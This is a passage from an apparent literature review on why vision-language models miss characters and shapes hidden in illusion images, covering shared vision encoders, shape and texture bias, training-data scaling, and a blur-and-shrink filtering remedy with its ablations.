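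The scores on original images closely match what we would expect if the models copied the numbers in the prompt. When the authors drew boxes by hand on a tenth of the faces, their boxes overlapped the reference boxes by 98%. Six of the eight models in the table scored above 99% on original faces. A model could easily beat careful human annotation by repeating the numbers it was given, but it is hard to see how it could do so by looking at the face. The same models also did poorly on the semi-guided task, where the prompt gives only one box (for a word, only a corner) and the model must find the rest. The authors call the guided task "attribute transcription".

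The prompt also tells the model to include only the features it can detect and to return an empty list if it cannot locate any. A model that cannot make out the face in a restyled picture would return an empty list and presumably score zero if it followed this instruction, but would score close to 100% if it ignored the instruction and copied. The 27B model may therefore have scored low because it followed the instruction more often, and the 3B Qwen model may have scored 85.33% because it copied almost regardless of the picture.

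The larger models may instead have used the restyled image but drawn boxes around the wrong things. Counting the empty answers would help distinguish these explanations. A better test would shift the boxes in the prompt by 100 pixels and check whether the model's answer shifts with them. Without such a test, the fall from 61.92% to 25.86% is weak evidence that larger models detect less in images.

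### The argument from shared vision encoders

Anvekar and colleagues, and Li and colleagues in the CamHarmTI paper, explain the small benefit of size in the same way. The models in a family have nearly the same vision encoder, so a flat score on hidden content as the language model grows suggests that the encoder limits accuracy.

The developers' reports largely confirm the first step, though the encoders are shared in different ways:

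- **Gemma 3** is the clearest case. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the 4B, 12B and 27B models share one encoder of about 400 million parameters, which Google kept frozen during training. The same image therefore produces the same encoder output in all three.
- **Qwen2.5-VL** has one encoder design but not identical encoders, as noted earlier. The joint training that the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* describes contradicts a remark by Anvekar and colleagues that the vision encoder "was never aligned jointly".
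- **Qwen3-VL** uses the 400-million-parameter encoder at both 8B and 235B, the two sizes in IlluChar. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* explains that the encoder starts from a published model, SigLIP 2, and receives further training.
- **InternVL3.5** has the same number of layers and the same vector length in its 4B and 8B encoders, as *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* documents.

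Outside these families, *Qianfan-VL* (2025) also describes 3B, 8B and 70B models that all have a 300-million-parameter encoder, which is less than half a percent of the largest model's size.

The second step of the argument is weaker. A flat score could mean that the encoder lost the hidden word, or that the encoder kept it and language models of every size ignored it. All these language models learn from images whose captions and questions mostly concern the obvious content, so a larger one might learn even more thoroughly to ignore hidden content. The scores for words formed by the scene are also so close to zero that a moderate improvement inside the model might not change its answers.

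Gemma 3's results are evidence against the claim that the encoder alone limits accuracy. Its accuracy at matching restyled faces rose from 25.67% at 4B to 43.16% at 27B. Both sizes used the same encoder, so the extra 17 points must have come from the later parts of the model. At 27B, those parts could use information in the encoder's output that they could not use at 4B. LLaVA's gain on words made of objects supports the same conclusion if its two sizes share an encoder, as Li and colleagues state.

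This reasoning applies to stylised faces and to letters with visible edges. It does not extend to words spelled out by a beach scene, because no larger model has yet identified enough of them to show that the encoder's output contains them. Settling that question requires an experiment that changes the encoder but keeps the same language model, or one that looks for the words directly in the encoder's output, rather than a comparison of model sizes.

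Newer families may make such comparisons harder to interpret. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists an encoder of 150 million parameters for the two smallest models, E2B and E4B, and one of 550 million for most of the larger ones. The 12B model has no separate encoder and passes patches of pixels straight to the language model. Comparing Gemma 4 E4B with a larger model in the family would change both the encoder and the language model.

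*What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) estimates how much information a model gains from an image, in nats, a unit based on natural logarithms. With about 260 image tokens, Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which has an encoder, gained 0.20 nats more than Gemma 4 12B, which does not. But the two also have different language models, so the encoder may not account for the whole difference.

### Classic illusions and humanlike answers

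An older study, *Grounding Visual Illusions in Language* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2023), found a much clearer effect of model size, but on a different kind of image. It tested whether models make the same mistakes as people on classic illusions of colour and size. The researchers made 100 images from 16 published illusions. In each image, two identical objects look different to people, such as two grey circles on backgrounds of different brightness.

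In the main task, the model had to say whether two objects were the same, first without the illusion and then with it. Answering "same" and then "different" counted as humanlike, while answering "same" both times counted as seeing no illusion. If the model got the first version wrong, the pair did not count, because the model could not make the basic comparison.

The table gives the number of answers of each kind, from the smallest model in each family to the largest.

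| Family | Sizes | Humanlike answers | "No illusion" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OFA | Tiny, Base, Large, Huge | 17, 78, 58, 60 | 172, 146, 73, 136 |
| Unified-IO | Small, Base, Large, XL | 33, 33, 115, 142 | 221, 62, 103, 34 |
| LLaVA | 7B, 13B | 13, 6 | 202, 195 |
| InstructBLIP | 7B, 13B | 91, 107 | 223, 121 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger models are closer to human perception and more susceptible to illusions. Unified-IO's results fit this conclusion well, and InstructBLIP's fit it to some extent. But OFA peaked at its second size, and LLaVA's humanlike answers fell from 13 to 6.

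In three other tasks, the models had to choose, describe or locate an object by how it looks to people, such as "the smaller orange ball". A model counted as humanlike only if it gave the human answer for both the original picture and a version with the objects swapped. No model exceeded 14.0% when choosing an object or 11.2% when describing one, but Unified-IO XL reached 44.5% when locating one.

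Zhang and colleagues calculated the correlation between model size and humanlike answers on each of the four tasks, separately for OFA and Unified-IO. All eight correlations were positive, and three were significant at the 5% level, but each was based on only four models. Larger models tended to give more humanlike answers, but these data cannot establish how strong the trend is.

The published averages imply about 400 questions per model in the main task. On average, roughly half of a model's answers did not count because it failed the version of the question without the illusion. Unified-IO XL, the most humanlike model, gave only 176 answers that counted. Of these, 142 (81%) were humanlike, which is about 36% of all the questions.

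Later tests by Ullman and Watanabe raise doubts about what a humanlike answer means, because models sometimes gave the illusion answer to pictures without the effect. The 2023 study partly avoids this problem because it included a version without the illusion, which a model that always answered "different" would fail. That version does not rule out the possibility that a model recognises a famous figure and repeats what people usually write about it. A larger language model has probably learned from more of that writing, which could produce the 2023 trend without any change in how the model processes the image. Neither later study directly tested how the trend depends on size.

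The 2023 result is consistent with the flat scores on hidden words. A model can give the humanlike answer to a classic illusion by reproducing a common human judgement, but that does not help it read a word hidden in a new picture.

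## Larger vision encoders and more training images

More training images and larger encoders make image-recognition networks much more robust to noise and similar damage. They have helped less when an object can be recognized only by its overall shape, as is the case for a word hidden in a scene. Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers, which assign a picture to one category from a fixed list. Classifiers test vision more directly because they have no language model that could fail to use what the encoder detects, but their results may not apply to a complete vision-language model.

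Developers can scale up a vision encoder by adding parameters, training it on more images, or raising the input resolution. Larger encoders are usually also trained on more images, so the effects of encoder size and training data are hard to separate.

### Shape bias and texture bias

In 2019, Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* described a German team's discovery that networks often recognise objects by their texture, while people go by shape. The cue-conflict test shows this with pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People usually see a cat, while a texture-biased network classifies the picture as an elephant.

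Shape bias is the share of shape answers among the answers that match either cue:

shape bias = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers)

Suppose a network classifies 100 such pictures, 30 by shape, 50 by texture and 20 as something else. Its shape bias is 30 ÷ (30 + 50), or 37.5%. The 20 other answers don't count, so a network with three shape answers, one texture answer and 96 wrong ones would score 75%. Shape bias therefore measures how often a network chooses shape over texture when it gives one of those two answers, and a high value does not prove that it recognises shapes well.

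A network's design affects its shape bias. A convolutional network computes each value in a layer from a small square of neighbouring values, often 3 by 3. *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (2022) enlarged the squares to 31 by 31 and greatly increased shape bias. The enlarged network also surpassed the shape bias of Swin, a transformer that limits attention to local windows. Qwen2.5-VL's encoder uses such windows in most of its layers, so its design might favour texture too, but the 2022 comparison covered only classifiers.

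Researchers still disagree about how strong the texture bias is. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) suppresses one kind of feature at a time instead of setting two against each other. By that test, networks trained on everyday photographs rely mainly on shape. Both results can be true, because a network may need shape for ordinary photographs and still follow texture when the two conflict. They also conflict in the beach picture, where the local detail shows a beach but the overall arrangement forms a word.

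### Training sets of up to a billion images

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 networks with 90 people on 17 sets of altered images. These included images with noise, blur or false colours, as well as sketches, silhouettes and cue-conflict pictures. People saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories.

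The number of training images had the largest effect on accuracy. Standard networks learned from about one million images, and the largest training set had 940 million. Ordinary convolutional networks trained on the largest set outperformed a small vision transformer trained on one million images. A large transformer trained on 14 million images exceeded average human accuracy over the 17 test sets.

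The best networks beat people on 12 of the sets, including those with noise, low contrast and false colours. People still did better on sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict pictures and blurred images, where the fine texture is missing or misleading. Training on more images narrowed the gap on these five sets too, but no network matched the human shape bias.

More data improved convolutional networks on the shape-based sets. This is evidence against the strongest form of Kayyam's (2026) argument in *CNNs Don't See Shape* that texture bias comes from the architecture of these networks and that more data will not fix it. Kayyam may still be right that more data cannot close the gap completely.

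A higher shape bias does not guarantee robustness either. Geirhos and colleagues tested five networks with adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to make it fail. More intensive training increased the networks' shape bias but also made them more vulnerable to random damage to images. Turning the image by 90 degrees lowered their accuracy by 50%.

Geirhos and colleagues also measured whether networks and people fail on the same images. Two observers who are each right 95% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 90.5% of images by chance, so the measure subtracts this expected agreement:

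error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

On the 12 sets where networks beat people, the more robust networks did not make more humanlike errors, though higher accuracy did go with more humanlike errors on the other five. Networks can therefore reach high accuracy on noisy images by processing them differently from people, and that approach might not work on hidden words.

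The human scores in this study are from people who only glanced at the images. With more time, people would probably have scored higher, as they did on IlluChar.

Newer networks do well even on unfamiliar distortions. *LAION-C* (2025) used synthetic distortions that were probably not in the networks' training data. The best networks roughly matched people on mosaics, vertical lines and glitches, and far outperformed the best person on images partly covered by stickers or geometric shapes. Older convolutional networks did much worse.

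### Encoders with billions of parameters

*Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) describes a vision transformer about 55 times the size of the 400-million-parameter encoder in Qwen3-VL-8B. The largest comparable transformer before it had 4 billion parameters. The paper reports improved robustness and the closest match at the time to how people weigh shape against texture.

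But a larger encoder can also have a lower shape bias. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) compares two large versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The 8-billion-parameter version was more accurate than the 5-billion-parameter one but had a significantly lower shape bias. One pair of models is not enough to establish a trend.

### From 1.2 million to 22 billion training images

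Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) made the widest comparison of training-set sizes in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*. They tested 36 classifiers trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images.

There were six kinds of alteration:

- random changes of colour, contrast and brightness
- semi-transparent circles over the image
- semi-transparent grids of nested polygons
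- objects cut out and placed on black or noisy backgrounds
- noise, blur and other damage from ImageNet-C
- artistic versions of objects, such as paintings and embroidery

The measure, called the attack success rate, is the share of images that a classifier gets right when they are clean but wrong after they are altered. If it recognises 800 clean images and then misclassifies 200 of them once they are altered, the rate is 25%. A lower rate is better. Despite the name, nobody tuned these alterations to a particular network.

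Averaged over the six kinds, the rate fell with the logarithm of the number of training images:

success rate = 55.53 − 3.16 × log₁₀(training images)

This gives a rate of about 36% for 1.2 million training images and 23% for 22 billion, a drop of only 13 points for an 18,000-fold increase. Each tenfold increase lowers the rate by the same 3.2 points, so each additional image helps less as the training set grows.

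When model size was fitted separately, the rate fell by 13.4 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. Because larger models tended to have larger training sets, Zimmerli and colleagues also fitted model size and the number of training images together. In that fit, the rate fell by 12.5 points for each tenfold increase in parameters and by only 0.46 points for each tenfold increase in images.

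The second number probably understates the value of more data, because the joint fit compares collections of very different quality. Two of the CLIP models had the same number of parameters and were trained on collections of different sizes assembled in the same way. The average rate was 27.1% with 400 million images and 24.3% with 2.5 billion, a drop of 3.5 points per tenfold increase in images.

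The parameter counts are also imperfect measures of encoder size. The counts for CLIP models appear to include the text encoder, and the count for PaliGemma includes a language model. DINOv2 provides a better comparison because all four sizes, from 23 million to 1.14 billion parameters, were trained on the same 142 million images. Robustness rose with size, and the largest version had the lowest rate of all 36 classifiers, 10.3%.

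DINOv2 is also the main exception to the trend with training data. Large SigLIP models, which learn from image-text pairs, trained on about 155 times as many images but did not quite match it. Swinv2-L, trained on 14 million images, reached 16.8%. Zimmerli and colleagues conclude that selecting images carefully can matter more than using more of them.

DINOv2's training method, which uses images without labels or captions, may also have helped. The average rates were 27.9% for training on image-text pairs, 28.4% for training without labels and 34.3% for training with labels, but the groups overlapped widely. The paper's conclusion calls the effect of the training method limited, although its abstract lists training objectives among the factors that matter more than scale.

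The table gives attack success rates, in percent, for four CLIP models with the same number of parameters. The rates depend heavily on the choice of images and the type of damage.

| Training collection | Images | Average of six kinds | Strongest ImageNet-C damage | Dense hexagon overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaCLIP, smaller | 400 million | 27.1 | 51.6 | 69.0 |
| MetaCLIP, larger | 2.5 billion | 24.3 | 45.5 | 72.7 |
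| DFN | 2 billion | 24.0 | 41.6 | 79.0 |
| LAION and COYO | 2 billion | 18.5 | 29.6 | 62.2 |

Training on the larger MetaCLIP collection helped the model handle noise and blur, but it did slightly worse when a half-transparent grid of nested hexagons covered the picture. Zimmerli and colleagues suggest that filtering for quality may have removed images of partly covered objects from the DFN collection, which would explain the DFN model's high rate on the hexagon overlay.

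Six people also classified pictures from ten easy categories with the hexagon overlay applied. Their accuracy stayed above 93% at every overlay strength. The next table gives the accuracy of five classifiers in percent.

| Classifier | Training images | No overlay | Weak overlay | Half-transparent overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 1.2 million | 99.90 | 89.32 | 26.17 |
| ResNet50 with overlay training | 1.2 million | 99.85 | 99.13 | 87.16 |
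| ViT-B-16 | 14 million | 99.72 | 98.24 | 59.49 |
| CLIP ViT-B-16 | 2 billion | 99.34 | 96.31 | 69.12 |
| DINOv2-B | 142 million | 99.97 | 99.26 | 86.52 |

A little training on images with the right kind of damage improved accuracy more than billions of additional images did. Zimmerli and colleagues overlaid a weak grid of triangles on half of ResNet50's training images and trained it for three more passes. This raised its accuracy under the stronger hexagons by 61 points without adding any parameters. The improvement carried over to new shapes and rotations but not to new colour schemes.

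This suggests that training on images with hidden content would help an encoder more than training on another billion ordinary photographs. CLIP scored high on Illusory VQA after training on such images, which is consistent with this. However, the overlay test, like the noise tests, measures how well a network ignores a pattern rather than how well it finds one.

### Objects shown by their outline alone

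A September 2026 study in *iScience* comes closer to the problem of hidden shapes. According to dpa-AFX's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues compared people with more than 200 networks of many designs. They altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some became black silhouettes, some showed only a texture such as fur, and some became rows of many small objects, which kept the inner details but destroyed the outline.

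None of the networks reproduced the human pattern of results across all conditions. They did worse than people whenever recognition depended only on overall shape. Geirhos and colleagues had found in 2021 that people outperformed networks on silhouettes, so the weakness persisted despite much larger training sets and encoders.

In a follow-up experiment, the team filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People still named the animal or object easily, but most networks failed and gave answers that described the filling instead of the outline, such as "crossword puzzle", "window screen" or "chain mail". Crosses were also the hardest filling for vision-language models in ChromouVQA, the test with figures made of coloured pieces.

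Networks trained on images and text together were closer to people overall, but they lost this advantage when the overall shape was disturbed or was the only clue. This matters because vision-language models often use encoders of that type. ABC Color's *La inteligencia artificial no es tan buena como los humanos para reconocer* (2026) includes the comment that current vision models are not entirely humanlike despite their enormous training sets.

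The press reports support the conclusion that every network tested did worse than people on overall shape. They do not break the results down by network size or release date, so they do not show whether the larger or newer networks came closer to human performance.

### Input resolution

The studies of classifiers offer little evidence about the effect of resolution. Geirhos and colleagues gave every network images of 224 by 224 pixels. Zimmerli and colleagues included versions with 224 and 384 pixels a side, but some of these also differed in patch size. One transformer cut a 224-pixel image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, while another cut a 384-pixel image into 144 patches of 32 by 32 pixels, so comparing the two would not isolate resolution.

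A higher resolution helps with small print because it gives each letter more patches, but it could make a large hidden letter harder to recognise. For example, a picture 1000 pixels wide might contain a letter 600 pixels tall with strokes 60 pixels thick. If the model shrinks the picture to 224 pixels a side and its encoder uses 14-pixel patches, the letter is about ten patches tall and each stroke about one patch wide. At 896 pixels, the letter is about 38 patches tall and each stroke almost four patches wide, so the encoder has to combine information from many more patches to recognise it.

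Two earlier results suggest that higher resolution is unlikely to help with large hidden letters unless the encoder also gets better at combining distant patches. Most models tested on IlluChar read small strings on noise far more often than large characters, and models that had failed on HC-Bench read nearly everything after the researchers shrank the images.

### From classifiers to vision-language models

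A classifier's robustness may be a poor guide to how well a vision-language model with a similar encoder reads hidden content. The encoder in the 8B and 235B Qwen3-VL models starts from SigLIP 2. Zimmerli and colleagues tested a SigLIP 2 model of the corresponding size, trained on about 22 billion images, and it was nearly as robust as the best of their 36 classifiers. Yet both Qwen3-VL models read fewer than 5% of the characters in IlluChar's scenes. The two encoders may not be the same version of SigLIP 2, and Qwen3-VL's received further training. Even so, an encoder with one of the largest training sets in the comparison was not enough for either model to read the hidden characters.

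This does not prove that the encoder is at fault, because the language model may fail to use a pattern that the encoder has kept. The classifier studies cannot separate these possibilities. A direct test would connect encoders of different sizes to the same language model, train each combination on the same data and test them all on the same hidden words. Training only the connector, as Lee and colleagues did with GLM-5.3, would reduce the compute needed. IlluChar's small strings on noise would be a good starting point, because several models already read some of them and a better encoder would probably raise the score.

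## Fine background detail as the cause of failure

Vision-language models can read most hidden characters once a program has blurred and shrunk the picture. Tu and colleagues used this method to raise Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on IlluChar from 13.0% to 84.0% without retraining the model. They conclude that fine background detail draws the model's attention away from the character, which they call high-frequency attention bias. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that the method works. Blurring and shrinking change the picture as well as the model's attention, and blurring alone left more than half of the large characters unread.

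### Measuring coarse and fine detail

The explanation starts from the claim that hidden characters lie in low spatial frequencies while backgrounds add high ones. Tu and colleagues checked this with a Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves:

F(u, v) = Σ I(x, y) · e^(−2πi(ux/H + vy/W)), summed over all pixels

I(x, y) is the brightness of the pixel in row x and column y, H and W are the image's height and width in pixels, and the i in the exponent is the imaginary unit. F(u, v) measures how strongly the image contains a wave that repeats u times from top to bottom and v times from left to right. The squared magnitude of F is the wave's energy. Tu and colleagues then added up the energy of all waves of about the same frequency, whatever their direction:

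E(r) = Σ |F(u, v)|², summed over all waves with r ≤ √(u² + v²) < r + 1

The comparison covered three bands: low (r up to 100), middle (300 to 400) and high (500 and above). Images with hidden characters had much more energy in the middle and high bands than the clean images, on both noise and scene backgrounds.

The finest possible vertical stripes are one pixel wide, so they repeat 500 times across an image 1000 pixels wide. The high band therefore contains almost only diagonal detail. The bands also leave gaps. The stripes in the letter described at the start repeat 250 times, which is between the low and middle bands.

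The measurement shows that the backgrounds add fine detail. It doesn't indicate whether the character itself is in the fine or the coarse detail, because E(r) describes the whole image. The stencil that guides the image generator is better evidence of this, because it fixes only broad areas of light and dark.

### Where the attention goes

Tu and colleagues mapped attention in CLIP's vision encoder to find out how fine detail affects a model. They took the regions with the top 20% of attention scores and measured how much of them lay on the characters.

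| Image | Share of high-attention regions on the character (%) |
|---|---|
| Clean | nearly 100 |
| Hidden character, unprocessed | 59.6 |
| Hidden character, fine detail removed | 73.7 |
| Hidden character, fine detail removed and picture shrunk | 88.3 |

Even in the unprocessed images, 59.6% of the strongest attention was on the character's area. The paper does not define this area. If it is the square around a 600-pixel character, it covers 36% of a 1000-pixel image, so it still received more attention than an even spread would give it. Yet the models read almost none of the large characters. Either a fairly modest loss of attention is enough to make a model fail, or something else is also wrong.

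CLIP was a stand-in for the six models in the accuracy tests. Tu and colleagues chose it because many vision-language models have an encoder of this type, but Qwen3-VL's encoder, for example, starts from SigLIP 2. They therefore repeated the analysis on two of the six models, Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Qwen3-VL-8B they used the model's own attention maps. Outside researchers can't access Gemini 2.5 Pro's attention, so for that model they used a RISE-style method, which covers random parts of an image and records how the output changes. As they removed more fine detail, both models' focus shifted toward the character and their accuracy recovered.

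The Gemini map measures which areas influence the answer, which is related to attention but not the same. There are no attention results for the other four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, which read almost none of the small strings on noise that most of the other models could partly read.

It is also uncertain whether an encoder misses a character because it attends to the background, or attends to the background because it has missed the character. In both cases, attention would return to the character after filtering. Telling them apart would require changing the attention without changing the image, which Tu and colleagues did not try. For instance, one could raise the attention scores of the character's patches in an unfiltered image. If Qwen3-VL-8B then read the character, the case for attention as the cause would be much stronger.

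### How the SMSP filter works

Tu and colleagues call their remedy the Strategy of Multi-Scale Perception, or SMSP. It imitates what their participants did when they squinted and moved back from the screen:

1. A Fourier transform turns the picture into waves.
2. The program deletes every wave above a cut-off frequency and turns the rest back into a picture, which is now blurred.
3. It shrinks the blurred picture and pastes it in the middle of a white canvas of the original size.
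4. It repeats these steps at two other strengths.
5. The model receives the original picture and the three processed ones together, with a prompt explaining that all four are views of the same image and contain the same hidden item.

The cut-off is a fraction λ of half the image's width, or 500λ cycles for an image 1000 pixels wide. At that width, the strongest setting (λ = 0.012) keeps detail up to 6 cycles across the image, and the mildest (λ = 0.05) keeps detail up to 25. The middle setting is their geometric mean, √(0.012 × 0.05) ≈ 0.0245, or about 12 cycles. The picture shrinks to 10%, 20% or 40% of its width.

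The next table shows the calculated effect of each setting on a 600-pixel character, the smallest that counts as large, and on a 150-pixel character, the largest that counts as small.

| Setting | Cycles kept across the image | 600-pixel character: cycles kept | final height (pixels) | 150-pixel character: cycles kept | final height (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 6 | 3.6 | 60 | 0.9 | 15 |
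| Middle | 12 | 7.3 | 120 | 1.8 | 30 |
| Mildest | 25 | 15 | 240 | 3.75 | 60 |

Tu and colleagues chose the strongest setting by trying different values on the largest characters in a validation set, and the mildest by doing the same with the smallest characters. A 600-pixel character at the strongest setting and a 150-pixel character at the mildest both end up 60 pixels tall, with just under four cycles left. In Qwen3-VL, 60 pixels is a little less than four patches. The match is approximate because characters vary in size within each group, but it suggests that a character's final size matters as well as the removal of detail.

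The name "high-frequency attention bias" also fits poorly with the cut-offs, all three of which lie well within the band that Tu and colleagues call low. Even the mildest setting deletes everything between 25 and 100 cycles, which includes objects such as a branch or window 10 pixels wide. The filter's success therefore does not show that the middle and high bands cause the trouble. A test of that claim would delete only the waves above 100 cycles and check whether the models could then read the characters. The published results support the claim that detail finer than a character's strokes makes the character harder for the models to read.

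### What the filter gains and costs

SMSP raised every model's accuracy on both noise and scene backgrounds. Without it, no model exceeded 28.5% on noise or 5.2% on scenes. The table gives accuracy with SMSP, in percent.

| Model | On noise | In scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 88.6 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 87.3 | 77.2 |
| GLM-4.5V | 83.5 | 69.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.8 | 56.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 62.9 | 50.2 |
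| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.6 | 41.9 |

These two figures imply an overall accuracy of about 84.3% for Qwen3-VL-8B, which the paper also reports in one place, though its abstract gives 84.0%. Claude still missed more than half of the characters in scenes. Tu and colleagues used the same settings for all six models. When they varied the settings slightly on other image sets, accuracy usually changed by only a few points, so slightly wrong settings are unlikely to explain most of Claude's misses.

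Changing the picture with SMSP helped far more than using a larger model. With SMSP, Qwen3-VL-2B read 78.2% of characters on noise and about 70% in scenes. Without it, the 235B model read only 20.0% and 4.4%, despite having more than a hundred times as many parameters. When both models used SMSP, the 235B model scored 10 to 12 points higher than the 2B model, so size still made some difference once the characters were readable.

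The filter also works on hidden content other than characters. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy rose from 34.0% to 97.5% on the hidden animals from Illusory VQA, from 22.0% to 88.0% on its digits, and from 8.5% to 51.5% on its clothing. On the harmful patterns from HatefulIllusion, it rose from 4.3% to 71.0%.

Blurring a picture would normally make ordinary questions about it harder to answer, so Tu and colleagues tested the filter on three general benchmarks. The table gives accuracy in percent.

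| Input | SimpleVQA | MMStar | RealWorldQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original picture only | 47.5 | 71.0 | 70.0 |
| SMSP, with the original | 46.5 | 68.0 | 71.0 |
| SMSP, without the original | 5.0 | 25.5 | 44.0 |

Accuracy hardly changed when the model was also given the original image. When it was given only the processed images, it lost most of its accuracy on SimpleVQA, so they are useful only as an addition to the original. All the scores are multiples of half a point, which is consistent with tests of 200 questions each. If so, the three-point loss on MMStar is six questions and may be due to chance.

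The extra pictures require more time and computation, and the published figures for both are probably too low. Tu and colleagues report that the input grows from 1,023 tokens to 2,949 and the time per question from 1.08 to 1.43 seconds. Each additional picture adds 963 tokens, so 2,949 tokens is the total for three pictures, but SMSP submits four. Four pictures would need 3,912 tokens, which the same table lists with a time of 1.77 seconds. That would make the increase in time about 64%, rather than 32%.

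### Removing detail and changing the size

The filtering results fit another explanation equally well. The encoder may be unable to represent a letter that spreads over dozens of patches, wherever its attention goes. Shrinking the picture reduces the letter to a few patches, which the encoder can represent. On this view, the shift in attention results from recognising the letter.

Tu and colleagues tested SMSP with parts removed on Qwen3-VL-8B, and the results help distinguish between the two explanations. The table shows percentage accuracy over both backgrounds. The first row is calculated from the published scores, and all other rows include the original picture as well as the processed ones.

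| Processed pictures | Large characters | Medium | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 10.0 | 44.6 |
| Shrinking without the filter | 31.8 | 84.3 | 87.9 |
| Filter without shrinking | 42.8 | 88.9 | 91.2 |
| Complete SMSP | 77.2 | 92.1 | 92.0 |
| Strongest setting only | 76.1 | 65.4 | 47.0 |
| Middle setting only | 54.3 | 90.5 | 74.7 |
| Mildest setting only | 15.1 | 87.2 | 88.0 |

The filter without shrinking raised accuracy on large characters from 1.3% to 42.8%. The characters stayed the same size, so removing detail must have helped. For medium and small characters, the filter without shrinking was nearly as good as the complete method.

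Adding the shrinking step raised accuracy on large characters by another 34 points, and removing more detail can't explain this gain. A picture 100 pixels wide can hold up to 50 cycles, but the strongest filter leaves only 6, so shrinking the filtered picture to that width removes practically no further detail. It does change the character's size on the patch grid and the white border around the picture.

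Shrinking the images without filtering them was not enough either. The characters had the same final size but more detail around them, and the model read only 31.8% of the large ones. It apparently needs both changes to read large characters. However, a sharp frequency cut-off leaves faint ripples around edges, which may interfere more with reading when the picture is shown at full size. Testing a gentler filter would show whether the ripples lowered the 42.8% score.

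Within each column of the table, the characters stay the same and only the processing changes. These comparisons also avoid the problem with comparing large characters to small strings, which differ in content as well as size.

Characters on plain white also test whether background detail causes the failures, because they have no background to attract attention. Qwen3-VL-2B read 97.9% of medium characters on white but only 67.2% of large ones. SMSP raised its score on large characters to 88.8%, the 4B model's from 75.0% to 96.6%, and Claude's from 75.0% to 86.6%. High-frequency attention bias cannot explain why shrunken copies help when the background is blank. They could help because the encoder handles characters well only up to a certain size, although seeing a difficult character four times may also help.

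A method from Illusory VQA blurs and then sharpens the picture, leaving the characters at full size. It raised the 2B model's score on large characters on white from 67.2% to 84.5%, which neither explanation clearly predicts. The method works at a single strength, and it lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on small strings on noise from 48.7% to 17.1%, presumably because it blurred the strings away. SMSP avoids this by supplying several strengths.

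### Shrinking alone on HC-Bench

In *SemVink*, Li and colleagues used an even simpler remedy. They shrank the HC-Bench images from 512–1440 pixels on one side to 32–128 pixels. All eleven models had scored close to zero on the originals, but scored between 91.07% and 100% on hidden text and hidden objects in the small versions. The abstract reports accuracy above 99%, but the table's average for hidden text is 97.1%.

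The evidence for the size range is limited because it comes from five models tested on one picture, in which a scene spells "New York". All five read it at 32 to 128 pixels, three read it at 8 to 32, and none read it above 128. The upper limit for other pictures would depend on the size of the hidden letters.

Li and colleagues also do not specify whether the scores for small pictures include answers to the hints that named the hidden item, or whether they tried each picture at one size or several. Counting those answers or trying several sizes would raise the scores, though probably neither alone would raise them from zero to over 90%, since the hints had hardly helped with the full-size pictures.

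Li and colleagues also tried to imitate squinting, mostly without success. They lowered the brightness and raised the contrast of the "New York" picture in three combinations, but none of the five models read the words. A fourth treatment, which combined edge detection, colour separation and contrast equalisation, helped only Qwen2-VL-7B. These results are consistent with those of Tu and colleagues, who imitated squinting by blurring the image. Raising the contrast strengthens the letter and the background detail by the same factor, so the letter is no easier to separate from its surroundings.

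LLaVA-1.5-7B is the most informative of the eleven models here because, in its standard form, it resizes every picture to 336 by 336 pixels before encoding it. A picture shrunk to 128 pixels is enlarged again, so the hidden word covers as much of the patch grid as before, and shrinking only blurs the picture. The model's accuracy still rose from zero to 91.07% on text and 98.21% on objects, which is good evidence that fine detail can hide a pattern even when the pattern's size on the grid stays the same.

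This is compatible with the results for large characters in Qwen3-VL. LLaVA's grid is only 24 patches wide, so each letter of a hidden word spans a few patches from the start. In Qwen3-VL, a large IlluChar character spans more than 37 patches, and the size itself seems to be an obstacle.

### Near-duplicate image vectors

Li and colleagues offer a second explanation for why shrinking works. They propose that a large picture produces many nearly identical image vectors, because neighbouring patches of sky or foliage look alike, and that this redundancy masks the hidden content. They count vectors as near-duplicates if their cosine similarity is above 0.95, and report about 1,000 near-duplicates for full-size pictures and about 10 for small ones. In one example, they counted 666 at 1024 pixels, 10 at 128 pixels and 6 at 32 pixels, and the models found the hidden content only in the two smaller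 versions.

A smaller image produces fewer vectors, so the number of near-duplicates would fall even if redundancy had nothing to do with the failure. It would be more useful to compare, across image sizes, the share of vectors that are near-duplicates.

The three counts are probably total numbers of image vectors, in which case they don't measure redundancy, or how similar the vectors are. Qwen2-VL, like Qwen2.5-VL, rounds a picture's sides to multiples of 28 pixels and produces one vector per 28-pixel square. A picture of 1024 by 512 pixels gives 37 × 18 = 666 vectors, and one of 128 by 64 gives 5 × 2 = 10. A picture of 32 by 16 is below the model's minimum size, and enlarging it to that minimum gives 3 × 2 = 6. The paper does not name the model or the picture's shape for this example, but all three results match its counts.

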